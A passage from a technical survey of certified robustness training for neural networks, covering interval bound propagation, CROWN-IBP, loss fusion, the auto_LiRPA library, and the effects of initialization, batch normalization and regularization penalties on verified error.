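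On CIFAR-10, keeping half the weight on the ordinary loss instead of lowering κ to 0 raised standard accuracy by 5 to 9 points and verified error by 2 to 3 points. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it improved both measures. Removing the ordinary loss from the start reduced verified error little, if at all, on these tests and gave worse results on MNIST.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a range of smaller networks with ramp-ups of different lengths. When the ramp-up was short, IBP training did not converge reliably on all of them with κ = 0 throughout. This fits the argument about collapse, since nothing then keeps the scores apart while the bounds are loose. Zhang and colleagues recommend lowering κ from 1 to 0 as a safe starting point, with a higher final value if standard accuracy matters more.

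Later work largely dropped the ordinary loss. After the warm-up, Shi and colleagues trained on the IBP loss alone, as did Mao and colleagues in their CTBENCH benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues brought κ back and included its starting and final values in an automated search over training settings. For plain IBP, the settings with the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy gave more weight to the ordinary loss than earlier work had, often with longer warm-ups and ramp-ups. Kaulen and colleagues call the gradual shift from the ordinary to the certified loss crucial for the best trade-offs. But their search changed many settings at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the shift, and the film-review experiment is a reason to doubt that the shift helps everywhere. Both their results and the film-review result are compatible with a fixed κ above zero.

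### Training with a larger radius than the test

The training ε doesn't have to equal the test ε. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and tested each at many radii. The lowest verified error at a test ε of 0.1 came from training at 0.2, and the lowest at 0.2 and 0.3 came from training at 0.4. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they trained at a radius 10% above the target, so a network meant for 8/255 was trained at 8.8/255.

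Networks trained with a larger radius than the one used at test time reportedly generalize better. A network usually has smaller margins on new images than on its training images, so if its bounds at the test radius are barely positive on the training images, many new images will fail certification. Training with a larger box leaves more margin at the test radius, and any proof at the larger radius also holds at the smaller one.

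Training at a larger radius lowers standard accuracy. On MNIST, the large network classified 98.34% of unchanged test images correctly when trained at a radius of 0.4, against 98.94% when trained at 0.2. The drop is larger on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues doubled both the test radius, from 8/255 to 16/255, and the training radius, the standard accuracy of IBP with κ going from 1 to 0 fell from 41.57% to 31.12%. Doubling only the training radius, for a test at 8/255, would lower it by about as much.

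Kaulen and colleagues let their search multiply the training radius by any factor from 1 to 2. For plain IBP, this factor strongly influenced the balance between standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, with larger factors giving higher certified accuracy. The training radius, like κ, can therefore be used to adjust this balance.

### Cross-entropy and the merged last layer

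Earlier work on training with bounds used a softplus loss, which applies log(1 + exp(−m̲ᵢ)) to each margin separately. Gowal and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy in the same MNIST experiment at ε = 0.4, with the ramp-up. The table shows the median verified error of ten runs per setting, with IBP as the verifier.

| Network | Hidden units | Softplus | Softplus, merged layer | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, merged layer |
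|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8,300 | 30.09% | 26.21% | 25.67% | 24.94% |
| Medium | 47,000 | 20.24% | 19.96% | 18.10% | 18.02% |
| Large | 230,000 | 18.32% | 18.03% | 16.39% | 16.33% |

Switching to cross-entropy without merging the last layer lowered the verified error by 4.4 points for the small network and by about 2 points for the larger ones. Merging the last layer helped much less when cross-entropy was already used. Network size mattered more than either change, since the large network with neither change did better than the small network with both.

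Cross-entropy probably does better because it concentrates on the worst class. Suppose an image has two wrong classes with margin bounds of −4 and −1. The softplus gradient weights them by 0.98 and 0.73, and the cross-entropy gradient by 0.94 and 0.05. The image is unproved as long as either bound is negative, and cross-entropy puts most of its weight on the bound furthest below zero. With only two classes in total, the two losses are identical.

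The runs were also fairly consistent. For the large network with cross-entropy and the merged layer, the middle half of the ten runs had verified errors between 16.00% and 16.74%. For the small network, the range was 23.10% to 26.63%, so a one-point difference between two small networks could easily be due to chance.

### The results of 2018 and a correction

Gowal and colleagues computed their headline verified errors using mixed-integer programming as well as IBP. For each test image, they wrote a mixed-integer program to check whether any change within ε could alter the network's answer. A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and here those variables record which unstable neurons are on. They gave Gurobi, a commercial solver, 10 minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that also failed, they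 counted the image as an error.

The table shows the results for their best network on each test. The last column gives the lowest verified error among the other methods in their main comparison, some of which they reran.

| Test | Test ε | Training ε | Standard accuracy | Verified error | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 98.94% | 2.23% | 3.01% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.4 | 98.34% | 4.48% | 7.27% |
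| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.4 | 98.34% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.4 | 98.34% | 14.88% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2.2/255 | 70.16% | 49.98% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8.8/255 | 49.49% | 67.96% | 73.33% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.011 | 85.18% | 37.60% | 37.56% |

IBP led most clearly on MNIST at the larger radii. At ε = 0.3, its verified error was less than half that of the best rival. It did worse than the linear relaxation of Eric Wong and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and the result on SVHN was a tie. This suggests that IBP gains most when ε is large. Gowal and colleagues concluded the same from their experience with the Wong method, which they found more effective at small radii.

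On downscaled ImageNet, an adversarially trained network had a standard accuracy of 48.48% and withstood PGD on 29.97% of the images, but the researchers could not verify its robustness on any useful share of them. The IBP network of the same design withstood PGD on only 9.12% of the images, but it had a certified accuracy of 6.13%.

The speed of IBP made these experiments possible. At the speeds Gowal and colleagues measured, training the small MNIST network for 100 epochs on one GPU took about six minutes with IBP and would have taken more than three hours with the Wong method. On CIFAR-10, the 3,200 training epochs offset part of IBP's advantage per epoch, but they could train for that long, and use a network with 230,000 hidden units, only because each step took little compute. They could not scale the Wong method beyond the medium network.

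The most quoted result in the table, a verified error of 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, needed a correction. That figure came from the solver, and IBP alone gave 68.44% for the same network. Zhang and colleagues report, after communicating directly with Gowal's team, that reaching 68.44% required an extra loss from PGD adversarial training, which is not part of the recipe above. Without that loss, the verified error was 73.52% with IBP as the verifier and 72.91% with the solver.

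This shrinks plain IBP's lead over the best competing result from more than five points to less than half a point. That result, a verified error of 73.33%, came from a method that trains a second network to compute the bounds, and it applies to a slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255. Plain IBP was still well ahead of the 78.22% that Wong and colleagues had reported at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues then lowered the IBP-verified error of plain IBP from 73.52% to 72.68% by using a smaller batch and cutting the learning rate later, and to 70.81% by also letting κ fall to 0. Crude bounds could therefore still match or beat tighter relaxations at this radius, but by a smaller margin.

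It is unclear why the 71.70% from the short CIFAR-10 run is better than the corrected result of the long run. Either the short run also used the PGD loss, or its small batches helped. The small batches are a plausible explanation because Kaulen and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that larger batches hurt certified training.

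## Using tighter bounds early in training: CROWN-IBP

Raising ε slowly and keeping some of the ordinary loss both help IBP training through its first epochs, but neither tightens the bounds. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2019 that training on IBP bounds alone often diverged, and that the outcome depended heavily on the network, κ and the length of the ramp-up. They attributed this to the loose bounds at the start, which leave the IBP loss so far above the true worst-case loss that the optimizer struggles to reduce it.

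CROWN-IBP uses IBP to compute the intervals of the hidden layers. Early in training, it computes the margins with CROWN, a linear relaxation that bounds each neuron's activation function between two straight lines. During the ramp-up, it gradually shifts to plain IBP margins.

### Two lines around each unstable neuron

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN to certify trained networks. An interval gives only a neuron's range, while CROWN's linear bounds also describe how the neuron varies with its inputs, so effects that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bounds.

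Take an unstable ReLU neuron whose input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. For every such z,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at z = l and z = u. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This rule minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2. The area is linear in α, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1. For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, the area is 0.5 at slope 1 and 4.5 at slope 0. A stable neuron needs no relaxation, because it computes either z or 0 throughout the box.

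The earlier Fast-Lin method gave both lines the same slope. CROWN chooses the lower line's slope separately for each neuron, which increased the average certified radius by up to 26%. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the radius rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and the computation took about 17 seconds per image on one processor core. Full CROWN is therefore practical for checking a trained network of this size, but far too slow to run on every training image in every epoch.

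### The backward pass

CROWN-IBP first runs IBP forward through the network and keeps the input interval of every ReLU. These intervals determine the two lines that bound each unstable ReLU. A second pass, running backward from the output, then uses these lines to compute lower bounds on the margins.

A margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons plus a constant. Where a neuron's weight is positive, the method replaces its ReLU with the lower line, and where the weight is negative, with the upper line. The result is a linear function of the ReLU inputs that never exceeds the true margin. Each of those inputs is in turn a weighted sum of neurons one layer earlier, so the method substitutes that sum, collects the terms and repeats the step. At the input layer this gives, for every x′ in the box,

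margin ≥ a · x′ + c,

where a has one coefficient per input coordinate. The smallest value of the right-hand side is a · x + c − ε Σ|aⱼ|, reached by moving each coordinate against the sign of its coefficient. The pass runs in the same direction as the backpropagation of gradients, but it carries the coefficients of a bound.

In network A from the earlier example, both ReLUs stay on throughout the box, so merging the layers gives (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 1.5 = 2x₂ + 1.5. The two paths from x₁ cancel before any absolute value is taken, and the bound at ε = 0.5 is 0.5, compared with −0.5 from IBP. The loss falls from 0.97 to its true worst-case value of 0.47.

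Network B shows that the choice of lower slope affects the bound. Both of its ReLU inputs range from −1 to 1, so u equals |l|, and the 2018 rule sets the slope to 1. The lower line for h₁ is then 2x₂ and the upper line for h₂ is 0.5 − x₂. The margin is at least 2x₂ − (0.5 − x₂) + 1.5 = 3x₂ + 1, which has a minimum of −0.5, while IBP gives the exact value of 0.5. With slope 0, the bound becomes x₂ + 1, and its minimum is also 0.5. The rule minimizes the gap at each neuron separately, which doesn't guarantee the best bound on the margin.

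Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, point out that slope 0 makes the relaxation of each ReLU provably tighter than the interval. In their example of a small network with two hidden layers, IBP bounds the output between −56 and 32. The backward pass with slope 0 gives −42 to 24.3, and the true range is −33 to about 18.9. The 2018 rule for the slopes would give a lower limit of −66, which is worse than IBP's. CROWN can also give much worse bounds than IBP on networks trained with IBP.

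### What the backward pass costs

In a network with L layers of n neurons each, an ordinary forward pass multiplies by L matrices with n² entries each, so it takes about Ln² operations. A backward pass for one margin multiplies a single row of coefficients by the same matrices, so it takes about the same number.

Full CROWN is slow because it also needs the input interval of every hidden neuron to draw the lines, and it computes each interval with a separate backward pass from that neuron. With about Ln hidden neurons, this takes on the order of L²n³ operations, or Ln times as many as a forward pass. CROWN-IBP gets all the hidden intervals from one IBP pass, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes, and runs backward only from the margins. With K classes, that means K − 1 backward passes. For a ten-class network with six hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, CROWN-IBP needs 9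 backward passes and full CROWN needs about 6,000 more.

Convolutional layers widen the speed difference between full CROWN and CROWN-IBP. Full CROWN has to multiply convolutions together, and graphics processors have no efficient operation for this. CROWN-IBP starts from the last layer's small matrix and moves its few rows back through each convolution with a transposed convolution, which is a standard and fast operation.

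In practice CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to train as IBP. The ratio stays well below nine because the method runs the backward pass only during the ramp-up and makes better use of the hardware. One medium-sized MNIST network took 17 minutes to train with IBP, about an hour with CROWN-IBP and 45 hours with the linear relaxation of Eric Wong and colleagues, even with random projections to speed it up.

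### Mixing the two bounds

The CROWN-IBP loss has the same form as the 2018 loss, with a second weight, β, between the two margin bounds:

training loss = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (cross-entropy of (1 − β) · IBP margins + β · CROWN-IBP margins)

Both methods give valid lower bounds on the margins, so any weighted average of the two is also valid. The second part of the loss is therefore still at least the true worst-case loss. In network A with β = 1/2, the averaged bound is 0, which gives a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.97 for IBP alone and 0.47 for the backward pass alone.

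In most experiments, β falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the ramp-up, while ε rises to its target. After that, training uses IBP alone, because linear relaxations tend to keep the weights too small when ε is large. The finished network is therefore adapted to interval bounds, and Zhang and colleagues verify it with IBP.

They also tracked the difference between the two bounds during training, averaged over the training images. For one large MNIST network and one large CIFAR-10 network, the CROWN-IBP margins were much better at the start of the ramp-up, but the difference then shrank almost to zero. Giving up the tighter bound therefore has little effect by the time β reaches 0.

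CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is the exception, where β stays at 1 for the whole run. Linear relaxations had already done better than IBP at this small radius, so Zhang and colleagues kept the relaxation and also verified with the CROWN-IBP bound. They chose β by this rule for each test and did not tune it.

### Results against plain IBP

The table compares IBP and CROWN-IBP on the large network from the 2018 experiments. Each row uses, for both methods, the κ setting that gave CROWN-IBP its lowest verified error. Zhang and colleagues trained at the same radii as in their comparison of κ settings.

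| Test | κ | Standard accuracy, IBP | Standard accuracy, CROWN-IBP | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 1 to 0.5 | 97.88% | 98.18% | 8.47% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 1 to 0 | 97.26% | 97.83% | 14.80% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 0 | 61.46% | 71.52% | 55.21% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 0 | 40.59% | 45.98% | 71.22% | 66.94% |
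| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 1 to 0 | 31.12% | 33.94% | 78.91% | 76.80% |

CROWN-IBP improved both measures in every row. The gain at 8/255 remains close to four points even against the best IBP result at any κ (70.81%).

The largest gain is at 2/255, where Zhang and colleagues report a verified error of 46.03%, almost ten points below the 55.88% that IBP gives for the 2018 network. But the slower solver had proved a verified error of 49.98% for that same 2018 network, which reduces the gap to about four points, although a stronger verifier might also lower the 46.03%. The linear relaxation of Wong and colleagues had reached 46.11%, so CROWN-IBP only matched it on verified error, but with standard accuracy about three points higher.

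On MNIST, the CROWN-IBP runs lasted 200 epochs and the IBP runs 100. The extra epochs don't explain CROWN-IBP's gain at ε = 0.3, because it reached a verified error of 7.01% on IBP's 100-epoch schedule, and the longer schedule made IBP worse by one to two points. At ε = 0.4, the longer schedule helped CROWN-IBP, which had a verified error of 12.84% on the shorter one. Repeating the CIFAR-10 runs on four GPUs instead of 32 TPU cores changed the verified errors by about half a point or less.

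To measure the full trade-off between standard and verified accuracy at 8/255, the researchers trained networks with 33 combinations of starting and final κ for each method. At 70% verified error, standard accuracy was about 55% with CROWN-IBP and about 45% with IBP. In a 2026 comparison by Kaulen and colleagues, IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the strongest guarantees among networks with higher standard accuracy, while the newer methods SABR and MTL-IBP had better trade-offs at higher certified accuracy.

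On MNIST, CROWN-IBP still needed a training radius larger than the test radius. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested at ε = 0.1, one network had a verified error of 0.01% on its training images and 5.63% on the test images, which is direct evidence of overfitting. A small ℓ1 penalty on the weights lowered the test error to 3.60%. A larger training radius also counters this overfitting.

### How stable the training is

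Results for one large network could come from careful tuning, so Zhang and colleagues trained 18 architectures on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, all small enough for a single GPU. They used ramp-ups of 10, 15, 30 and 60 epochs on MNIST and 30, 60, 90 and 120 on CIFAR-10, with the same three κ settings as before. For each combination they compared the best, median and worst verified error across the architectures, with the training radius equal to the test radius.

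The table shows part of the results for the longest ramp-ups. Each cell gives the best, median and worst verified error.

| Test | Networks | κ | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 8 medium | 0 | 10.43%, 10.83%, 11.99% | 7.46%, 8.47%, 8.57% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 10 small | 0 | 16.72%, 18.89%, 37.42% | 15.38%, 18.57%, 24.56% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 8 medium | 0 | 55.47%, 56.41%, 58.54% | 49.57%, 50.83%, 52.59% |
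| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 8 medium | 0 | 72.75%, 73.23%, 73.82% | 70.79%, 71.61%, 72.29% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 8 medium | 1 to 0.5 | 74.84%, 75.59%, 97.93% | 73.48%, 74.69%, 76.66% |

On the medium networks with κ = 0, the worst CROWN-IBP result was better than the best IBP result in all three tests shown. The instability is clearest in the worst cases. One IBP network at ε = 8/255 classified about 46% of unchanged images correctly but had a verified error of 97.93%, so it had almost no guarantees. On the small MNIST networks at ε = 0.4, the medians differ little, but the worst IBP network was almost 13 points worse than the worst CROWN-IBP network.

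CROWN-IBP also did better than IBP across the ramp-up lengths, including the short ones where IBP with κ = 0 did not converge reliably. It still needed fairly long schedules to reach its best results, but on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 0.2, a short ramp-up lowered the verified error by reducing overfitting.

IBP sometimes did slightly better than CROWN-IBP. For the small MNIST networks at ε = 0.4, IBP had a lower best verified error in one κ setting (16.10% against 16.22%) and a lower median in another. Differences of that size are within the usual variation between runs. When the researchers repeated CROWN-IBP training five times on each of ten MNIST networks, the standard deviation of the verified error was mostly 0.3 percentage points or less and at most 0.9.

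### Loss fusion: one backward pass for all classes

The backward pass of CROWN-IBP still takes K − 1 times as long as a pass for one margin. This is tolerable for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but TinyImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. Xu and colleagues removed this factor with a technique they call loss fusion.

Training requires only an upper bound on the loss, which is a single number, rather than a bound on each margin. Loss fusion therefore treats the sum inside the logarithm of the cross-entropy, S = 1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ), as the network's output and runs one backward pass from it.

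The exponential function is curved, so it needs a relaxation like the one for ReLU. IBP provides an interval for each −mᵢ, and over that interval the exponential lies below the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Replacing each exponential with its line turns the sum into one weighted combination of all the margins. The backward pass then needs only one row of coefficients, regardless of the number of classes. Its total computation grows with network size in the same way as IBP's.

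For network A at ε = 0.5, IBP bounds the margin m between −0.5 and 3.5, so −m lies between −3.5 and 0.5. The line over that interval gives S ≤ 2.446 − 0.405m. The backward pass gives m ≥ 0.5, so S is at most 2.244 and the loss is at most 0.81. This bound is tighter than the IBP loss of 0.97 but looser than the 0.47 from CROWN-IBP without fusion, because the line has to cover the whole IBP interval.

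Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser than the usual loss bound if both start from the same margin intervals. They note that this condition fails in practice. The fused version takes its margin intervals from IBP, while ordinary CROWN-IBP first computes tighter margin intervals for the loss. Fusion therefore mainly saves time and memory.

Loss fusion saves a lot of time and memory when there are many classes. Using four GPUs with 11 GB of memory each, Xu and colleagues timed a seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalization. On CIFAR-10, with 256 images per batch, one epoch took 22 seconds with IBP, 56 with CROWN-IBP and 33 with CROWN-IBP and loss fusion. Fusion also halved CROWN-IBP's memory use, from 20.5 to 10.3 GB. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP without fusion was limited to 12 images per batch and took 4,344 seconds per epoch. With fusion, it could use 600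 images per batch and took 98 seconds per epoch, about 44 times faster.

Loss fusion allowed Xu and colleagues to train with linear relaxations on TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet, which no one had done before. It also made larger architectures possible on CIFAR-10, including DenseNet and WideResNet, which ran out of memory without it at the same batch size. The table shows some of the results. Both methods used the same training settings, and the verifier was IBP.

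| Test | Network | Standard accuracy, IBP | Standard accuracy, fused CROWN-IBP | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, fused CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Seven-layer | 42.05% | 46.29% | 69.56% | 66.62% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | WideResNet | 41.93% | 46.11% | 70.04% | 67.77% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Seven-layer | 21.46% | 21.58% | 87.96% | 87.31% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | WideResNet | 26.46% | 27.82% | 85.15% | 84.14% |

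The verified error of 66.62% is close to the original CROWN-IBP's 66.94%, so the looser fused bound did no visible harm, although the networks and schedules differ. The gain over IBP was two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 but about one point or less for these networks on TinyImageNet. Larger architectures didn't help on CIFAR-10, where the plain seven-layer network had the lowest verified error. On reduced ImageNet at 1/255, a WideResNet reached 8.73% certified accuracy and 16.23% standard accuracy, compared with 6.13% and 15.96% for the 2018 IBP network.

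These runs were still long. The ramp-up alone took 800 of 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, 400 of 800 on TinyImageNet and 80 of 240 on reduced ImageNet. The ramp-up was smoothed, with an exponential phase of 40%. As in the original method, β fell from 1 to 0 over the full ramp-up, so the rest of the run used IBP alone. Shi and colleagues later reached lower verified errors in a small fraction of these epochs, using IBP with better initial weights and normalization.

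### The auto_LiRPA library

Before 2020, researchers had to derive and program linear bounds by hand for each new type of network. Xu and colleagues released auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that derives them automatically from a PyTorch model. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, the family of methods that includes CROWN. The bounds are differentiable, so the training loss can include them directly. According to auto_LiRPA's *Examples*, loss fusion is essential for training with these bounds on TinyImageNet and reduced ImageNet, and makes training about 50 times faster.

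The library represents a network as a graph of operations and runs the backward pass over it. It processes an operation only after everything that depends on it, and adds the coefficients where branches meet. In the residual block h + g(h) with g(h) = −0.5h, the branches' coefficients of 1 and −0.5 add up to 0.5, which is exact, whereas IBP gives 1.5. The library also handles changes to the weights instead of the input, and other kinds of allowed input changes.

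Xu and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on short film-review sentences in which an attacker could replace up to six words with synonyms. Their IBP baseline could not use the six-word limit, so it had to assume that every word might change. With linear bounds, a small dynamic program finds the worst choice of up to six replacements. For a Transformer after ordinary training, IBP certified 0.6% of the test sentences and linear bounds certified 38.7%. After certified training, the difference almost disappeared. Over five runs, the Transformer's certified accuracy averaged 77.4% with linear bounds in the early epochs and 76.6% with IBP throughout, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 points. For an LSTM, a recurrent network, the averages were 76.6% and 76.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

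## Initial weights, normalization and short schedules

CROWN-IBP deals with loose early bounds by computing tighter ones, whereas Shi and colleagues kept plain interval bounds in their 2021 work. They attributed the need for long ramp-ups to the usual random initial weights, which make the intervals explode from layer to layer, and to IBP training, which then switches off most of the neurons. With different initial weights, batch normalization after every layer and two penalty terms, they trained a CIFAR-10 network in 160 epochs. Its verified error was lower than that of earlier convolutional networks trained for 2,000 epochs or more.

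### How fast the intervals grow

Intervals grow in an untrained network because of how IBP computes their widths. If a neuron has weights w₁ to wₙ and its inputs have interval widths δ₁ to δₙ, its interval has width |w₁|δ₁ + … + |wₙ|δₙ. The initial weights are random and independent of the input widths, so the expected width is n · E|W| · E(δ), where E|W| is the average absolute value of a weight.

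The ReLU that follows halves the width on average. The initial weights are symmetric around zero, so an interval from l to u is as likely as its mirror image from −u to −l. An interval from −1 to 3 has width 3 after the ReLU, and its mirror image, from −3 to 1, has width 1. Together they keep 4, half of their combined width of 8. The same holds for every such pair. Shi and colleagues call the resulting growth factor from one layer to the next the difference gain:

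difference gain = (n/2) · E|W|

For a convolution, n is the number of input values that one output neuron sees, so a 3 by 3 filter over 64 channels has n = 576.

PyTorch, the most common library for training networks, by default draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which Shi and colleagues call Xavier initialization. The average absolute weight is 1/(2√n), so the gain is √n/4. At n = 32,768, the size of one fully connected layer in their experiments, the gain is 45.25. Other common schemes are worse at this size, with a gain of about 72 for the orthogonal initialization that Gowal and colleagues used and above 100 for Kaiming initialization, which was designed to keep ordinary signals stable in ReLU networks.

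Shi and colleagues instead chose the weights so that the gain is exactly 1. For a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is σ√(2/π). Setting (n/2) · σ√(2/π) = 1 gives

σ = √(2π)/n.

They call this IBP initialization. Their main network, CNN-7, has five convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 512 neurons and an output layer. The table gives the expected interval width in its six hidden layers at ε = 8/255, without batch normalization. Each input interval is 16/255 ≈ 0.063 wide. No ReLU comes before the first layer, so the halving doesn't apply there.

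| Hidden layer | n | Growth, PyTorch default | Width, PyTorch default | Growth, IBP initialization | Width, IBP initialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 2.60 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 576 | 6.00 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 576 | 6.00 | 5.9 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1,152 | 8.49 | 50 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1,152 | 8.49 | 423 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 32,768 | 45.25 | 19,100 | 1 | 0.13 |

Residual connections need an extra correction because adding the interval widths of the two branches doubles the expected width when the gain is 1. Shi and colleagues cancel this doubling by halving the weights that follow each residual connection.

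### The signal shrinks too

IBP initialization keeps intervals narrow by using very small weights. At n = 32,768, their standard deviation is about 0.00008, roughly 42 times smaller than the PyTorch default. Weights this small also shrink the signal.

Each hidden layer after the first multiplies the variance of the signal, meaning the values computed from unperturbed images, by (n/2) · Var(W). This factor is 1/6 for the PyTorch default and π/n for IBP initialization. Over layers 2 to 6 of CNN-7, the signal's standard deviation falls by a factor of about 90 with the default and about 7 million with IBP initialization. Over the same layers, the intervals widen relative to the signal by a factor of about 10 million with the default and 7 million with IBP initialization, so by this measure IBP initialization is hardly better.

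In a network without activation functions, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant scales the true output range and the IBP interval equally, so their ratio stays the same. Mao and colleagues proved in 2023 that at initialization, the IBP interval becomes looser relative to the true range as a network gets wider or deeper, and rescaling the weights can't prevent this.

IBP initialization keeps the interval bounds, and therefore the initial loss, in a range where the optimizer can work. But early in the ramp-up, ε is small and IBP training is close to ordinary training, which suffers when the signal fades from layer to layer. Shi and colleagues give this as a reason why the initialization alone may not lower the verified error.

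### Neurons that switch off

The second fault develops during training. If a neuron's input interval lies entirely below zero, the neuron is inactive and its output is 0, with no width. If the interval lies entirely above zero, the neuron is active and passes on the interval's full width. Gradient descent can therefore narrow the final intervals by making neurons inactive.

Suppose a hidden neuron ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and enters the margin with weight 2. It adds 2 to the center of the margin's interval and 1 to the radius, so it raises the lower bound by 1. If it enters with weight −2, it lowers the bound by 3, and lowering its bias by 1.5 removes that loss. Even a useful neuron can lower the bound through some paths, because the width of its interval spreads through all later layers.

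A neuron that is inactive for an image gets no gradient from that image. If it is inactive for every training image, it is dead and rarely recovers. In the extreme case, every neuron in a layer dies and the network gives every image the same scores. This collapse occurs when training starts at the full ε. Shi and colleagues found more inactive neurons when they shortened the ramp-up.

They also measured how much batch normalization changes this. They trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 160 epochs with their initialization and penalties, and switched centering (subtracting the mean) and scaling (dividing by the standard deviation) on and off.

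| Batch normalization | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Standard accuracy | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.37% | 90.57% | 42.64% | 69.91% |
| Centering only | 13.48% | 84.73% | 44.64% | 68.07% |
| Scaling only | 16.94% | 80.40% | 45.59% | 67.78% |
| Both | 21.30% | 75.90% | 48.28% | 65.58% |

Only 2% to 3% of neurons were unstable in each of the four networks. Nine in ten neurons were inactive without batch normalization, and three in four were still inactive with it.

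Centering helps because it sets each neuron's batch average to zero before the learned shift is added. A neuron then tends to be positive for some images and negative for others, instead of negative for all of them. It is less clear why scaling helps. Shi and colleagues conjecture that it makes the loss easier to minimize, so training is less likely to reduce the loss by switching neurons off.

### Batch normalization in every layer

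Earlier certified training used batch normalization in only some layers, if at all. The CNN-7 of Xu and colleagues had it after the convolutions but not after the fully connected hidden layer, which has 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues put it after every convolutional and fully connected layer except the output layer.

Batch normalization uses the mean and variance of the unperturbed images for both ends of each interval. If each end were normalized with its own mean, both would be centered on the same value, and the results would no longer bound the network's outputs. In the CTBENCH benchmark, Mao and colleagues describe using the statistics of the unperturbed images as the best practice so far.

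Batch normalization also interferes with the new initialization. If a layer's weights all shrink by the same factor, so does the standard deviation of its outputs, and dividing by it restores the intervals to their old width. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis omits batch normalization, which may weaken the effect, but they still measured a benefit. In the first epoch, the log ratio of the last layer's interval width to the input's was 11.56 with IBP initialization and 16.29 without it. Within a few epochs the values were 11.24 and 11.90, so most of the advantage disappeared early in the ramp-up.

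### Two penalties for the ramp-up

To hold the widths down for longer, Shi and colleagues add two penalties to the loss. The tightness penalty compares the average interval width in each hidden layer, Δᵢ, with the average width at the input, Δ₀:

tightness penalty = (1/(τm)) · Σ ReLU(τ − Δ₀/Δᵢ)

The sum is over the m hidden layers, and τ is a tolerance set to 0.5. A layer adds nothing while its intervals are at most twice as wide as the input's. If they are 10 times as wide, the ReLU term is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The term never exceeds 0.5, however wide the intervals become.

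The drawback of this cap is that the penalty barely changes once the intervals are very wide. Making a layer's intervals 1% narrower lowers the penalty by about 0.001 when they are 10 times as wide as the input intervals, but by only about 0.00000003 when they are 300,000 times as wide, as in the last hidden layer of the worked example with PyTorch's default weights. This probably explains why the initialization and the penalty work better together. In the training curves, the tightness penalty fell faster with both than with the penalty alone.

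The penalty also depends on batch normalization. Without it, training could satisfy the penalty by shrinking all the weights, which would make the signal vanish along with the intervals. Batch normalization fixes the scale of the signal, so the intervals can narrow only if the weights are better arranged.

The balance penalty counteracts the drift towards inactive neurons. Let cⱼ be the center of neuron j's input interval and c̄ the average center in the layer. Two ratios compare the active neurons with the inactive ones:

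α = (sum of cⱼ over active neurons) / (−sum of cⱼ over inactive neurons)

β = (sum of (cⱼ − c̄)² over active neurons) / (sum of (cⱼ − c̄)² over inactive neurons)

balance penalty = (1/(τm)) · Σ [ReLU(τ − min(α, 1/α)) + ReLU(τ − min(β, 1/β))]

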